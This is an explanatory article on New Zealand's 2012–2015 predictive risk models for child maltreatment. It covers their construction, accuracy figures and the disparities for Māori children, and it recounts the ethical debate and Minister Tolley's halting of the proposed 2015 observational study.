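# New Zealand's child maltreatment prediction model and the Algorithm Charter

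## What did the ministry plan to do, and why?

Between 2012 and 2015 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development studied whether government records could predict, around the time of birth, which children would suffer abuse or neglect. A University of Auckland team built a first model in 2012, and the ministry's own analysts then built another that covered nearly all newborns. The ministry proposed a "prospective observational study" to test the idea on children whose outcomes were not yet known. According to the ministry's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, officials would have given every child born in 2015 a risk score, then followed official records for two years to see whether the high-scoring children were the ones with recorded maltreatment. Families would have received only the usual services. In November 2014 Anne Tolley, the new Minister for Social Development, told officials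 to stop. The public learned of her decision only in July 2015. According to *Not on My Watch!*, Ballantyne's 2021 thesis on the episode, Tolley then gave the press an image of a ministry document with her handwritten objection on it.

### Predictive risk models and substantiated findings

A predictive risk model is a formula that uses the records an organisation already holds about a person to estimate the probability of a later event. To build one, researchers take a large group of people whose outcomes they know, find which recorded characteristics were associated with the outcome, and give each characteristic a weight. They then test the formula on people they left out of the first step. If it performs well enough, a computer can apply it to people whose outcomes are still in the future.

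The score is only a probability. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred babies a 40 per cent risk, about forty of them will have the outcome it predicts, but the score cannot distinguish those forty from the other sixty. The model's weights also do not identify causes. A parent's years on a benefit may raise a baby's score simply because long benefit receipt and findings of abuse have tended to occur in the same families.

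The English National Health Service had already used predictive models for four years to identify patients likely to return to hospital, according to *Vulnerable Children*, the report on the Auckland model by Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012). They searched the literature in four languages and found no child protection agency that had used one.

Child protection agencies had checklists, or "actuarial" tools. A social worker answers a fixed set of questions about a family, and the answers produce a risk rating. The rating therefore depends on who fills in the form. Vaithianathan and colleagues cite an Illinois study in which caseworkers inflated scores to get children accepted for services. Ballantyne reports something similar in New Zealand, where many social workers told a researcher that they filled in an earlier computerised risk form to support decisions they had already made.

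With a predictive risk model, a computer calculates the risk score instead of a social worker. A social worker fills in a checklist for a child who has already come to someone's attention, whereas a computer can run the model on every child in a database, including children nobody has expressed worry about. But the model can use only what an agency has recorded. It might miss a mother's severe postnatal depression or an abusive adult who has only just moved into the household, examples the Ministry of Social Development gave in *Predictive Modelling*, its published answers to common questions.

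Researchers also need a recorded outcome for the model to predict, and no database records abuse itself. Both New Zealand models used the substantiated finding, a social worker's recorded conclusion that a child has suffered neglect or physical, sexual or emotional abuse. The ministry's report on its own model, *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), describes how social workers reach a finding. Someone notifies Child, Youth and Family (CYF), the child protection service, of a concern, and staff decide whether it needs further action. If it does, a social worker may join the police in an investigation or carry out a broader assessment of the family, and may record a finding after either.

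Abuse that nobody reports never becomes a substantiated finding. The number of findings also depends on official practice. Findings of emotional abuse rose after the police began notifying CYF about every child present at a family violence incident they attended. According to figures in the New Zealand Government's *The White Paper for Vulnerable Children, Volume I*, emotional abuse accounted for 12,114 of some 21,500 findings in the year to June 2012, and it often meant that a child had witnessed family violence. A model of substantiated findings therefore predicts a mixture of what happens in families and what officials notice and record. Most of those findings also concerned maltreatment very different from the child killings that had put the subject on the political agenda.

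### The ministry and the politics of the time

The ministry paid welfare benefits and, after a merger in 2006, also ran CYF. It therefore held long-running records of families' benefit histories and of their dealings with child protection, and did not need another department's permission to combine them.

Child deaths and serious injuries prompted the plan. The New Zealand Government's *The White Paper for Vulnerable Children, Volume II* lists the inquiries. A 2000 report on the death of a boy, James Whakaruru, found that agencies had "worked without reference to each other". A 2003 report on the deaths of the sisters Saliel and Olympia Aplin blamed fragmented responsibilities and the lack of a lead agency. In 2011 Mel Smith, who had inquired into the serious abuse of a nine-year-old girl, concluded that no single agency fully understood the risks to a child. Notifications to CYF also more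 than doubled between 2007 and 2012, reaching 152,800 a year, and three in five led to no further action. Some of those families needed help but fell short of the threshold for statutory intervention, so they received little beyond an assessment.

Paula Bennett, Minister for Social Development from 2008 to 2014, convened an Experts' Forum on Child Abuse in November 2009. Its members wanted agencies to share data routinely. Ballantyne notes that they did not think this required new computer systems, since people in different agencies could simply talk to each other. Bennett followed the forum with a consultation document, the government's *Green Paper for Vulnerable Children*, published on 27 July 2011. In it, the prime minister, John Key, expressed concern about the results public services were achieving despite hundreds of millions of dollars in extra spending over ten years.

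The Green Paper contained 43 questions for the public, some about information sharing, and drew almost 10,000 submissions. It did not directly mention a predictive model, so people had no chance to comment on the idea that later caused much of the argument. Yet Ballantyne points to evidence that the ministry had been working on predictive risk modelling since at least 2010.

Much of the appeal of a predictive model came from a policy that the National Party government of the time called social investment, which meant spending early on carefully selected people so that the state would spend less on them later. Ballantyne contrasts this with European versions of social investment, which put money into services for everyone. Bill English, the finance minister and deputy prime minister, was the policy's leading advocate. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), a teaching case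 for public servants, reports his argument that the government owed it to taxpayers, and still more to people in need, to use every tool available. Bennett compared the ministry's use of data with what corporations had done for decades. Brendan Boyle, the ministry's chief executive, had previously been the government's chief information officer.

Child maltreatment fitted the investment argument well. Ministers put the cost of each abused child at an extra $750,000 over a lifetime. Vaithianathan and colleagues estimated that a home-visiting programme for the riskiest fifth of cases would cost $48,000 for each finding of maltreatment it prevented. They offered this estimate as an illustration, not a recommendation, and assumed that the programme would cut maltreatment by 46 per cent, as overseas studies had found. If it cut maltreatment by only 10 per cent, 27 families would have to take part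 to prevent one finding.

By 2015 the ministry was using predictive models in other areas. One estimated who would stay on a benefit for a long time, and another estimated which school leavers aged 15 to 17 would enter the benefit system within three years.

### The White Paper proposal

The government set out its decisions in the White Paper for Vulnerable Children, published on 11 October 2012 according to Bennett's ministerial statement of that day, *White Paper for Vulnerable Children released* (2012). Ballantyne gives October in his first chapter but July in his timeline. Vine's *Green Paper for Vulnerable Children* (2012) lists a ministerial release of 27 July that already carried the White Paper's name, which may explain the mistake.

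Ministers had considered and rejected a law obliging professionals to report suspected abuse. They feared that a flood of notifications would hide the serious cases, and they believed that government agencies already knew of the vast majority of seriously abused children. On that view the information existed and the task was to put it together sooner. Volume II sets out how the predictive tool would do this, and the ministry's 2014 report adds detail on the last step:

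1. A computer would link the records that government already held on a child, the child's caregivers and other children in the family. The first research used the ministry's own benefit, child protection and youth justice data, and work had begun on adding other agencies' records.
2. The model would calculate the child's risk of maltreatment, before or at birth in many cases, and recalculate it as new records arrived.
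3. If the score crossed a set threshold, the system would send the child's contact details to a local Children's Team. For children below the threshold it would keep no record of the score.
4. The Team would assess the child's needs and the family's strengths in full. The government expected the model to flag some children who were in no danger, so a skilled professional such as a paediatrician or social worker had to look at each case.
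5. If the assessment pointed to a need, someone the family already knew, such as a midwife, might get in touch and offer support.

Children's Teams were also new. Each would bring together professionals from different services in one area, draw up a single plan for the child and appoint a lead professional to see it through. The Teams were to work with children whose risk was just below the threshold for CYF to intervene under its statutory powers. Frontline professionals could also refer children, including those with low scores. When the White Paper appeared, the Teams did not yet exist and the government had not confirmed the locations of the first two trial sites. Nobody could yet measure how much the service would benefit the families referred through the tool.

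The details of flagged children would also go into a shared database, the Vulnerable Kids Information System. Britain had closed a comparable database, ContactPoint, in 2010, partly because of doubts about its security. New Zealand ministers stressed a difference between the two: ContactPoint had held records on every child in England, while theirs would hold only those of children above a threshold of concern. The computer would still have had to process the records of many more children to identify the ones above the threshold.

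The two volumes differ on how many families this would involve. Volume I says the tool would allow professionals to identify between 20,000 and 30,000 vulnerable children and families. In Volume II, the same figure covers everyone who would need intensive work each year, including children CYF was already protecting, which would leave fewer new families for the tool to find. Officials expected close to half of the children or their caregivers to identify as Māori.

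Volume II also lists objections to the tool. It could undermine professional judgement, brand parents as potential abusers and score families without their knowledge. The government left the question of parental consent to a feasibility study and made the tool's introduction depend on that study and on trials at pilot sites. The Ministry of Social Development later confirmed that no other proposal in the White Paper had this condition, and explained that the government had wanted more certainty about the benefits and risks. In her statement on the day of publication, Bennett did not mention the condition and said "we will develop a comprehensive risk predictor tool".

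### The research team and the two models

The ministry had commissioned the University of Auckland to find out whether such a tool was possible. Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist who directed the university's Centre for Applied Research in Economics, led the project. She was also leading a pilot that scored patients leaving Auckland hospitals for their risk of readmission, and the ministry's project applied that method to child protection.

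Two more economists, Tim Maloney and Nan Jiang, came from AUT University, also in Auckland. Irene de Haan, a social work lecturer, and Claire Dale, a research fellow, worked on child protection. Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, covered ethics and later wrote the ministry's main ethical review of predictive modelling. The remaining member was Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin trace the tool's history to her earlier work. In 2011 she and a co-author, Needell, studied which facts about children born in California in 2002 predicted contact with child protective services before the age of five. Her model used a handful of variables, while the Auckland team started with more than two hundred.

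The team delivered its report in September 2012, a month before the White Paper. Its prototype model covered only children whose families received a main welfare benefit before the child turned two. The researchers saw an ethical problem in scoring only the children of people on benefits. They recommended extending the data to all children, adding health records and carrying out a full ethical evaluation before anyone used the model. They also advised agencies, in general, to respond to a high score only with voluntary services.

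The ministry adopted these recommendations in a separate model, which its own analysts built and reported on in February 2014. The model would score children within about three months of birth. It covered an estimated 94 per cent of newborns because it used birth registrations as well as benefit records.

Later accounts often treat the two models as one. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin describe the tool in Tolley's briefing as the Auckland team's work and say that it rated children in families on benefits. When the Ministry of Social Development publicly explained the university's model and the proposed observational study, it also did not mention that it had built its own model in between. The study Tolley stopped, which covered every child born in 2015, could not have used the university's prototype, because that prototype had no way to score a child whose family never claimed a benefit.

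## How did the models work, and how accurate were they?

The Auckland prototype and the ministry's model both used regression, a standard statistical method for setting the weights in a predictive model. Much of the gap between their published accuracy figures comes from differences in which children they scored, when they scored them and how far ahead they predicted.

### The 2012 prototype

The ministry gave the Auckland team de-identified, linked benefit and child protection records for 57,986 children who were born between January 2003 and June 2006 and were on a benefit before the age of two. Vaithianathan and colleagues scored benefit spells, which are periods when a child is included in a caregiver's benefit. A new spell began when a family with the child came onto a benefit or changed to another type, or when the child's caregivers changed, for example because a mother's new partner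 joined her claim. The children had 103,397 spells in total, though 56 per cent had only one. The model calculated a new score for each new spell, so a child's calculated risk could rise or fall over time.

The researchers built the model on a random 70 per cent of the sample and tested it on the other 30 per cent, because a formula with many variables can fit chance patterns in the data used to build it and then perform badly on new cases. They constructed 224 variables, ranging from the caregiver's age to police reports of family violence involving a partner's other children, and ran a stepwise probit regression. Probit regression turns a weighted sum of characteristics into a probability. In the stepwise version, the software repeatedly drops variables that add too little and refits the model, which in this case left 132 variables. The 2012 report gives the significance level for dropping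 a variable as 0.02, but *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the same work, gives a much looser 0.20.

On the test sample, the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 76 per cent. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 per cent, and perfect ranking would give 100 per cent. The team described this result as "fair, approaching good".

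The researchers also sorted spells into ten equal groups by score. Of the children whose first spell fell in the riskiest tenth, 48 per cent had a maltreatment finding by age five, compared with about 2 per cent in the lowest tenth. The journal version shows that they calculated these percentages on the full sample, including the part used to build the model. This may make the model look more accurate than it is, though probably not by much with so many cases.

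They compared the AUC with that of mammography in women without symptoms. They added that findings of maltreatment, which 5.4 per cent of all New Zealand children had by age five, were more than twenty times as common as breast cancer among the women the country routinely screened. The comparison holds only for ranking ability. A woman with a suspicious mammogram can have further tests to establish whether she has cancer, but no test can establish whether someone will abuse a baby in three years' time.

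### The ministry's model

For *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children*, the ministry's analysts linked birth, benefit, child protection, sentencing and health records. They built their models on children born from 2007 to 2010, between 62,000 and 63,000 a year, and predicted whether each child would have a finding of maltreatment by the age of two. Following children only to that age let the analysts use recent births, so that the models would reflect current official practice.

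Only 2.3 to 2.8 per cent of these children had a finding by age two. The analysts kept every child with a finding but only a sample of the others, so that the others would not dominate the data. They then split the records 70/30, as the Auckland team had. They chose stepwise logistic regression, which is similar to probit, because it performed about as well as other methods and made it easy to see which predictors mattered. The AUC was 87 per cent for children born in 2007 and 2008 and 89 per cent for the two later years. Adding health records did not improve it, so the analysts left them out of the data they recommended for any trial.

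Three predictors stood out across the versions they tested. The technical companion to *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* shows how strongly each was associated with findings among children born in 2010:

- Where another child in the family had a recent child protection history, 17 per cent of newborns had a finding by age two, against 1.7 per cent of the rest.
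- Where the mother or main caregiver had spent more than 80 per cent of the previous five years on a benefit, the rate was 11 per cent. Where she had spent no time on one, it was 0.3 per cent.
- Where a parent or caregiver had been in contact with child protection services as a child, the rate was also 11 per cent, against 1.5 per cent of the rest.

The baby's sex and birth weight were the least useful predictors. The records contained very little about what protects children, such as support from the extended family.

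The ministry model's AUC of 89 per cent and the prototype's 76 per cent measure performance on different tasks, so the higher figure does not by itself show that the ministry's model was better. When the ministry's analysts rebuilt their model using only children who were on a benefit by three months of age, a population much closer to the prototype's, the AUC fell to 74 per cent. However, among the 3,000 children born in 2007 whom each version scored highest, about 31 per cent had a finding by age five.

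Including newborns from families with no recent benefit history raises the AUC. Most newborns are in this group, few children in it ever have a finding, and almost any model will rank them low. They add many easy comparisons, which raise the AUC without helping anyone tell one high-risk family from another. The models also predict over different periods. Circumstances at birth predict events in infancy better than events years later, so a model with a two-year horizon has an advantage over one that predicts to age five.

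### A worked example from the 2007 births

The analysts applied the version of the model built on 2010 births to 62,273 children born in 2007 and followed their records to age five. By then, 3,008 of the children had a maltreatment finding. If officials had flagged the 5 per cent with the highest scores, they would have flagged 3,114 children, of whom 951 had a finding by age five and 2,163 did not. The other 2,057 children with findings scored too low to be flagged.

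The model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged children who had a maltreatment finding, was 30.5 per cent (951 ÷ 3,114). Choosing children at random would have given 4.8 per cent, so the model did about six times better than chance. Its sensitivity, the share of children with a finding whom it flagged, was 31.6 per cent (951 ÷ (951 + 2,057)). The two percentages are close only because the number of children flagged was close to the number with findings. Keddell (2016), in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, mistakenly gives the sensitivity, 31.6 per cent, as the share of flagged children with a finding.

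Moving the threshold improves one measure at the expense of the other:

| Share of children flagged | Number flagged | Finding by age five | No finding | Children with findings missed | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 623 | 263 | 360 | 2,745 | 42.2% | 8.7% |
| Top 5% | 3,114 | 951 | 2,163 | 2,057 | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Top 10% | 6,227 | 1,585 | 4,642 | 1,423 | 25.5% | 52.7% |

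Even in the top 1 per cent, most flagged children had no finding. Officials would have had to flag 6,227 children to reach just over half of those with findings, and about three-quarters of those flagged would have been false positives. The ministry's analysts judged the model against a standard for a "good" predictor of maltreatment that a researcher named Leventhal proposed in 1988. It required a positive predictive value of at least 25 per cent (meaning up to three in four flags may be wrong), sensitivity of 40 to 60 per cent, and at least 90 per cent of children without the outcome left unflagged. Flagging the top 7 to 10 per cent met all three conditions, which only one tool had done in a review of earlier tools.

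Some of the false positives were families with difficulties. By age five, 57 per cent of the children in the top 5 per cent had been notified to the authorities at least once, so roughly a quarter of the group had a notification but no finding of maltreatment. The analysts expected the share with findings to reach about four in ten by age ten.

The prototype seems to do better at a similar scale, but the two teams matched records differently. Vaithianathan and colleagues estimated that flagging the riskiest fifth of first spells would pick out 3,284 children a year, of whom 37 per cent would have a finding by age five. New Zealand has no single number that identifies a person across agencies, so analysts had to link records by name, date of birth and similar details. For their main results, the ministry's analysts accepted only very close matches to avoid attaching one person's history to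 another, so they missed some genuine links, including links to findings. When they used looser rules, as the Auckland team had, the positive predictive value for the top 3,000 children rose from 31 to 37 per cent.

Record matching also affected which children the model flagged. Of the 3,000 children who scored highest under the strict matching rules, 403 (about one in seven) dropped out of the top 3,000 under the looser ones. The analysts recommended that someone check the links between records before passing on any child's details.

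The model could not reliably identify the children at risk of serious physical harm. The analysts tried to predict either a finding of physical abuse or a hospital admission for injuries of the kind maltreatment causes. About one child in a thousand had this outcome by age two. Of the 3,000 children with the highest risk scores for this outcome, fewer than 4 per cent had it by age five, and the analysts concluded that such a model was not feasible.

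### Substantiation as a measure of harm

All of these figures measure how well the models predicted findings of maltreatment, not maltreatment itself. The ministry's analysts wrote that assessing the models' true accuracy was "not possible because much of the abuse and neglect that occurs goes undetected". Some of the 2,163 children counted as false positives may have suffered abuse that nobody reported, as may some of the roughly 59,000 children the model did not flag.

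Keddell, a social work lecturer at the University of Otago, argues that abuse goes undetected more often in some kinds of family than in others. Families who deal with welfare offices, the courts or charities have more people watching them who might report a concern, so the model may rank them too high. If abuse went undetected equally often in every kind of family, the model would understate everyone's risk but still rank families in roughly the right order.

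Keddell's best example is the most powerful predictor, an older sibling's child protection history. CYF already kept alerts on women whose earlier children it had removed, and monitored their pregnancies. If staff took the new baby into care at birth, they would record another finding. The link between the two children's records then partly comes from CYF's own monitoring. Using the scores to decide whom to watch could strengthen this link with each round of new data. She calls this "ratcheting", and the ministry's analysts raised the same concern.

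Keddell also argues that findings depend on which office handles a case. In 2014 the number of children with findings, as a share of those notified, ranged from 26 per cent in Canterbury to 50 per cent in the Midlands region, and among individual offices from 16 per cent in Timaru to 54 per cent in Taumarunui. In the ministry's model, the local CYF office was the fourth most useful predictor. Keddell reasons that if offices differed only because their areas had different levels of need, this variable would have dropped out once the model took family circumstances into account.

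That inference is too strong. The analysts had included the office partly to capture local conditions that their other variables missed, such as deprivation and the availability of services, as well as differences between caseworkers. An office may also substantiate a smaller share of cases because people in its area report more minor concerns, rather than because its staff define abuse more strictly. Some of Keddell's own figures fit this explanation. In Wairoa, people reported 11.3 per cent of all children to CYF, and staff substantiated 18 per cent of those cases. In Ōtara, the figures were 4.7 and 45 per cent. Both places had findings for about 2 per cent of their children. The available figures cannot separate these explanations, so nobody could say how much of a child's score reflected the habits of the local office.

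The ministry's analysts tested whether a different outcome would change the results by building models to predict notifications, investigations or assessments, and findings other than emotional abuse. The AUCs ranged from 86 to 90 per cent. Whichever outcome they used, 31 to 32 per cent of the 3,000 highest scorers had a finding of some kind by age five. The choice of child protection record therefore made little difference, but CYF produced all of those records, so the test could not show how well the models would have predicted harm that CYF never heard about.

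### Results for Māori children

Neither model used ethnicity as a predictor. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported in their journal article that including it made very little difference to performance, but they did not publish the analysis. The scores were still related to ethnicity, because several of the strongest predictors were more common among Māori families. Of Māori babies born in 2007, 25 per cent had a mother or main caregiver who had spent more than 80 per cent of the previous five years on a benefit, compared with 12 per cent of all babies. They were also twice as likely as all babies to have a caregiver with a child protection history of their own.

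Among children whose ethnicity was recorded, Māori children made up 28 per cent of the 2007 births, 61 per cent of those with a finding by age two, and 69 per cent of the 3,000 highest scores. Their share of the highest scores was therefore somewhat larger than their share of children with a finding. The size of this gap is uncertain because a tenth of the high scorers had no recorded ethnicity. If children without a recorded ethnicity are included in the totals, the Māori shares fall to about 59 per cent of those with a finding and 62 per cent of the highest scores.

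The ministry's tables also make it possible to compare errors. Flagging the top 5 per cent of all children would have meant flagging about 11 per cent of Māori children. Subtracting the ministry's figures for Māori children from its totals gives approximate results for everyone else, including children of unknown ethnicity:

| Outcomes by age five | Māori children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
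| Number of children | 17,288 | 44,985 |
| Children with a finding | 1,738 (10.1%) | 1,270 (2.8%) |
| Children flagged | 1,902 | 1,212 |
| False positives | 1,271 | 892 |
| Positive predictive value | 33% | 26% |
| Sensitivity | 36% | 25% |
| Share of children without a finding who were flagged | 8.2% | 2.0% |

The ministry said the model was more accurate for Māori children than it was overall, which was true of its positive predictive value and sensitivity. But the model would also have flagged about 8 per cent of Māori children who had no finding of maltreatment (1,271 of 15,550), compared with about 2 per cent of other children who had no finding (892 of 43,715).

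Both descriptions are correct, because findings were more than three times as common among Māori children. When recorded rates differ that much, a model that ranks both groups reasonably well will put a larger share of the higher-rate group above any threshold, including more children who turn out to have no finding. Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether closer surveillance explains some of the higher rate of findings, and therefore some of the extra flags. The ministry said it did not know whether the recorded rate matched the real one, and had begun research on the question.

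The ministry had asked for a review that drew on the skills of a Māori epidemiologist. In *External Peer Review*, Baxter (2013), a public health specialist at the University of Otago, examined an interim report from April 2013. The report gave detailed accuracy figures for children overall but not for Māori children separately, although they made up most of those the model would flag. Baxter found too little information to be confident that the tool was sound for Māori families. She concluded that it would disproportionately misclassify their risk and urged "extreme caution" before any rollout.

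The final report gave the accuracy figures she had found missing. She had also asked whether the analysts could include household income and overcrowding, but the final model still measured poverty mainly by time on a benefit, which also measures contact with the state.

As one remedy, the analysts tested separate models for Māori and other children. Officials would take the highest scorers from each in proportion to the group's share of known cases. This barely reduced accuracy, with the positive predictive value for the top 3,000 falling from 30.7 to 30.1 per cent. But it would have been harder to carry out, because more than a third of the high-scoring babies had no birth registration at three months, and officials would have had to infer their ethnicity from their parents'. It also would have done little about the gap between 8 and 2 per cent, since Māori children would still have made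 up about 60 per cent of those flagged. Any bias in CYF's findings would have carried over into the quotas, because the target came from those findings.

In a later thesis, *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, Barmomanesh (2025) tried to reduce the gap in errors directly. The thesis's new models were for a different decision, triage, which is how to respond after someone has reported concern about a child. They predicted whether CYF or its successor would record a further serious concern within four years. Such concerns are far more common among children already notified than among newborns, so the error rates are much higher and don't directly measure the accuracy of the ministry's model.

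An ordinary logistic regression ranked Māori and other children by risk about equally well, with AUCs of 70 and 71 per cent. But at a cut-off of 50 per cent risk, it flagged 62 per cent of the Māori children who had no later recorded concern, compared with 32 per cent of the other children who had none. Barmomanesh then refitted the model with a penalty for unequal flagging and error rates. The false positive rate fell to 52 per cent for Māori children and rose to 43 per cent for the others, while the overall AUC fell by less than one percentage point.

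Narrowing the gap had other drawbacks. Part of the reduction came from flagging more non-Māori children who had no later concern. The model also flagged fewer of the Māori children who did have one, 79 per cent instead of 86. It became less well calibrated between the groups, so a social worker had less reason to assume that the same score meant the same risk for a Māori child and a non-Māori child.

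## Why was the observational study stopped, and was the objection sound?

The ministry already had a favourable ethical review of predictive risk modelling when the proposed observational study reached Anne Tolley. But the review had considered using risk scores to offer families help. The study would have produced scores without offering the families anything new, which made it harder to defend.

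### The ethical case before the halt

In 2012 the ministry contracted Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, to carry out the full ethical evaluation that the Auckland team had recommended. In *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, Dare (2013) made seventeen recommendations and concluded that using such a model was "ethically justified provided the recommendations below are addressed".

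Dare thought the rights at stake conflicted, since a child's right to protection may clash with a parent's right to privacy. He therefore weighed the competing interests rather than treating a right as overriding every other consideration, as some philosophers do. He also compared the model with existing child protection practice, in which social workers already missed children in danger and intervened in families that posed no danger. He saw the chance to reach vulnerable children early as the main benefit, but it depended on the model finding the right children and on services that could help them.

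Many of Dare's conditions were meant to limit the harm of a mistaken flag, because most flagged families would never have a finding of maltreatment. Dare thought families should be free to refuse any help offered, since forcing them to accept it would threaten the rights of people who had done nothing wrong, might make the help less effective and could affect minority groups most. Only senior, experienced staff should see the scores, under a specific duty of confidentiality, and they should be trained to avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports a belief one already holds. Dare also worried that stigma could contribute to maltreatment by isolating families and putting them under more pressure.

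He also wanted existing universal services to continue, with intensive help added for high-risk families. Nurses and community health workers already saw young children under a national programme called Well Child/Tamariki Ora, but Dare considered these visits too light to prevent much maltreatment. Making them more intensive might lose families' trust in the programme, and would impose close attention on many households with no raised risk.

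Dare had worked on the project as a member of the 2012 team. In October 2012, eleven months before he completed the review, he published a newspaper article headed "Abuse Prediction Tool Too Vital To Ignore". Ballantyne finds many of the article's arguments repeated in the review. In the review, Dare took the Auckland team's claims about accuracy as given and offered no legal assessment. The ministry did send the review to international experts for comment.

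Emily Keddell, the Otago social work lecturer, reached a less favourable view in a 2015 article, *The Ethics of Predictive Risk Modelling in the Aotearoa/New Zealand Child Welfare Context*. She objected to the use of families' information without consent and to the stigma of a high score, and saw no clear evidence that the benefits outweighed these harms. Dare's condition that engagement be voluntary only partly addresses her objections, because a parent who turned down a visit would still have been scored without being able to refuse.

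Keddell also argued that the model treated maltreatment as a problem of individual families and so drew attention away from poverty and other social causes. A government could reduce poverty and target services at the same time. Her objection is stronger if targeted services replace efforts to reduce poverty, and Dare's recommendation on universal services could not by itself prevent that.

The Ministry of Social Development published a separate review of the ethical issues for Māori, which it says Anton Blank of the Mana Ririki Trust wrote with five others. Three of those five, Dare, Irene de Haan and Rhema Vaithianathan, had worked on the Auckland model, so this review was not independent of the project either. Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015) summarises the concerns of ethics reviewers and other critics, which included stigma for Māori and for people on benefits as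 groups. Keeping individual scores confidential would do little about this stigma, because people who never saw a score could still learn that the model flagged Māori children more often and draw conclusions about Māori parents.

The feasibility study received ethics approval in November 2012, and the National Ethics Advisory Committee affirmed the approval in February 2013. The committee also recommended that the ministry make the data available for other approved research, which the ministry arranged through Statistics New Zealand. This approval covered research on past records, but an expert group on information security, known as AEGIS, recommended that Children's Teams trial the model if the ministry put Dare's safeguards in place.

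### What the study would have involved

An inter-agency working group was more cautious than AEGIS. According to the Ministry of Social Development, it advised officials to put off using the model to refer children to Children's Teams. Nobody yet knew whether the Teams helped families, and they might not have room for the children referred. The model might also add little, because many district health boards, the regional bodies that ran public health services, had started their own schemes to identify vulnerable pregnant women. The group proposed the observational study as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. It had three aims:

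1. Officials would test a system close to the one they might eventually use, to learn whether records arrived quickly enough and whether computers could link them accurately to the right child.
2. They would find out whether professionals were already identifying the children whom the model ranked highest.
3. They would follow official records to see whether the model predicted outcomes for new babies as well as it had for children born years earlier.

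McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* reported that, according to documents released in 2015, officials planned to link data on children, parents and siblings every week or fortnight for two years. For the second aim, they would recruit district health boards with well-developed ways of spotting families in need. The boards would list the babies born in 2015 whose parents were candidates for intensive preventive services. After two years, officials would compare the lists with the model's scores.

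The ministry planned to rely on research exceptions in the Privacy Act rather than ask parents for consent. Families would have received their usual services. An independent Data and Safety Monitoring Board would have overseen the study and, in consultation with the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, could have required intervention in cases such as those of very high risk. The ministry also intended to monitor whether the model flagged too many Māori children relative to their share of known cases.

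Officials wanted to finish this phase by the end of 2016 and begin a large trial of a working model at the start of 2017. By then, a baby born in December 2015 would have had only about a year of follow-up.

The study did not yet have final approval. The Vulnerable Children's Board, which brought together the chief executives of social sector agencies, had agreed to preparatory work but expressed concern about the study's ethical risks and timing. It was waiting for further advice in December 2014. Meanwhile, the ministry applied to the Central Region Health and Disability Ethics Committee and asked it to hear the application in secret, citing the confidentiality of advice to ministers.

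For the application, the ministry commissioned two academics to give the committee differing views. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, wanted the whole project stopped. He thought child abuse was caused mainly by poverty and its effects, and that predicting it "marginally better" had little value. He also thought a model trained on CYF's findings would at best confirm what CYF already knew or believed. But he called the scientific design excellent and regretted that so much work had gone into it.

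Aron Shlonsky of the University of Melbourne, who studied evidence-informed practice, found the proposal "very compelling". He expected a model to reduce individual bias in assessing risk and to help agencies direct scarce resources. But he warned that successful targeting could lead governments to cut universal services, and that prediction was pointless unless effective help followed. Dare and Pierse had each raised a version of one of these points, so the study's supporters and opponents agreed on some of the risks.

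### Tolley's decision and its disclosure

Tolley received the briefing, *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling: Design for Testing and Trialling*, in November 2014. It described two pieces of work for the next phase, the observational study and a test of whether risk scores helped social workers triage reported concerns. According to Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, officials asked her only to note their progress. She wrote on the paper, "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", and ordered work to stop.

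Accounts differ on how much work she stopped. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, who quote from the briefing, write that she halted both strands "immediately". Ballantyne writes that she halted the observational study but allowed the triage test. According to the ministry, she told officials to stop all work on the study, and a decision to proceed with triage testing followed in December. This fits either account, because the Vulnerable Children's Board had already been waiting until December to decide on both strands.

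According to McLean, the ministry assured Tolley in December that a live triage system would not create a list of children with potentially high needs. It would combine a child's records only after someone had reported a concern and a social worker had asked for the information. This gives some support to Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, because officials would have had good reason to offer the assurance if Tolley had also objected to unused scores in the triage strand.

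The ministry withdrew its ethics application before the committee considered it. For eight months the public heard nothing about the cancelled study. In May 2015 the ministry told a newspaper about its plans for the triage test, but, as Ballantyne points out, the article did not mention that the minister had stopped a much larger project.

The story broke on 30 July 2015, after documents were released under the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom of information law. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin report that Tolley expected the briefing to come out eventually and arranged for its release with her notes on it. She told the NZ Herald that officials had been carried away by their early results and that she did not think anyone had "sat back" to consider the proposal. This was unfair to the officials, because the ethics application listed identifying high-risk children without offering a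 routine response as one of the study's risks, and the chief executives had raised ethical concerns before she did.

Labour, then in opposition, tried to connect the study to Tolley's predecessor, Paula Bennett. Ardern (2015) argued in *Bennett’s legacy a test for Tolley* that the government had approved such a trial in 2012, when Bennett was minister. Bennett's spokesman told the Herald that she had not seen the proposal or been briefed on it. Both accounts could be partly right, because the 2012 White Paper committed the government to trials of a predictive model but did not set out this study.

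### The claim that officials would withhold services

Much of the public anger came from the belief that officials would leave children in danger to see whether the model was right. Tolley told the Herald that the government would not "stand back and watch children being abused or neglected". Newstalk ZB's *Tolley puts a stop to child abuse study* reported that nobody would have acted on any risks the children faced. Jacinda Ardern, Labour's children's spokesperson, said the plan would leave high-risk newborns without intervention.

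This was a mistake. A midwife or neighbour who was worried about a baby could still have called CYF, and CYF and the police would have responded as usual. The researchers would not have visited homes and would have learned of abuse mainly from CYF's records of reports, so CYF would already have known about the cases they could see.

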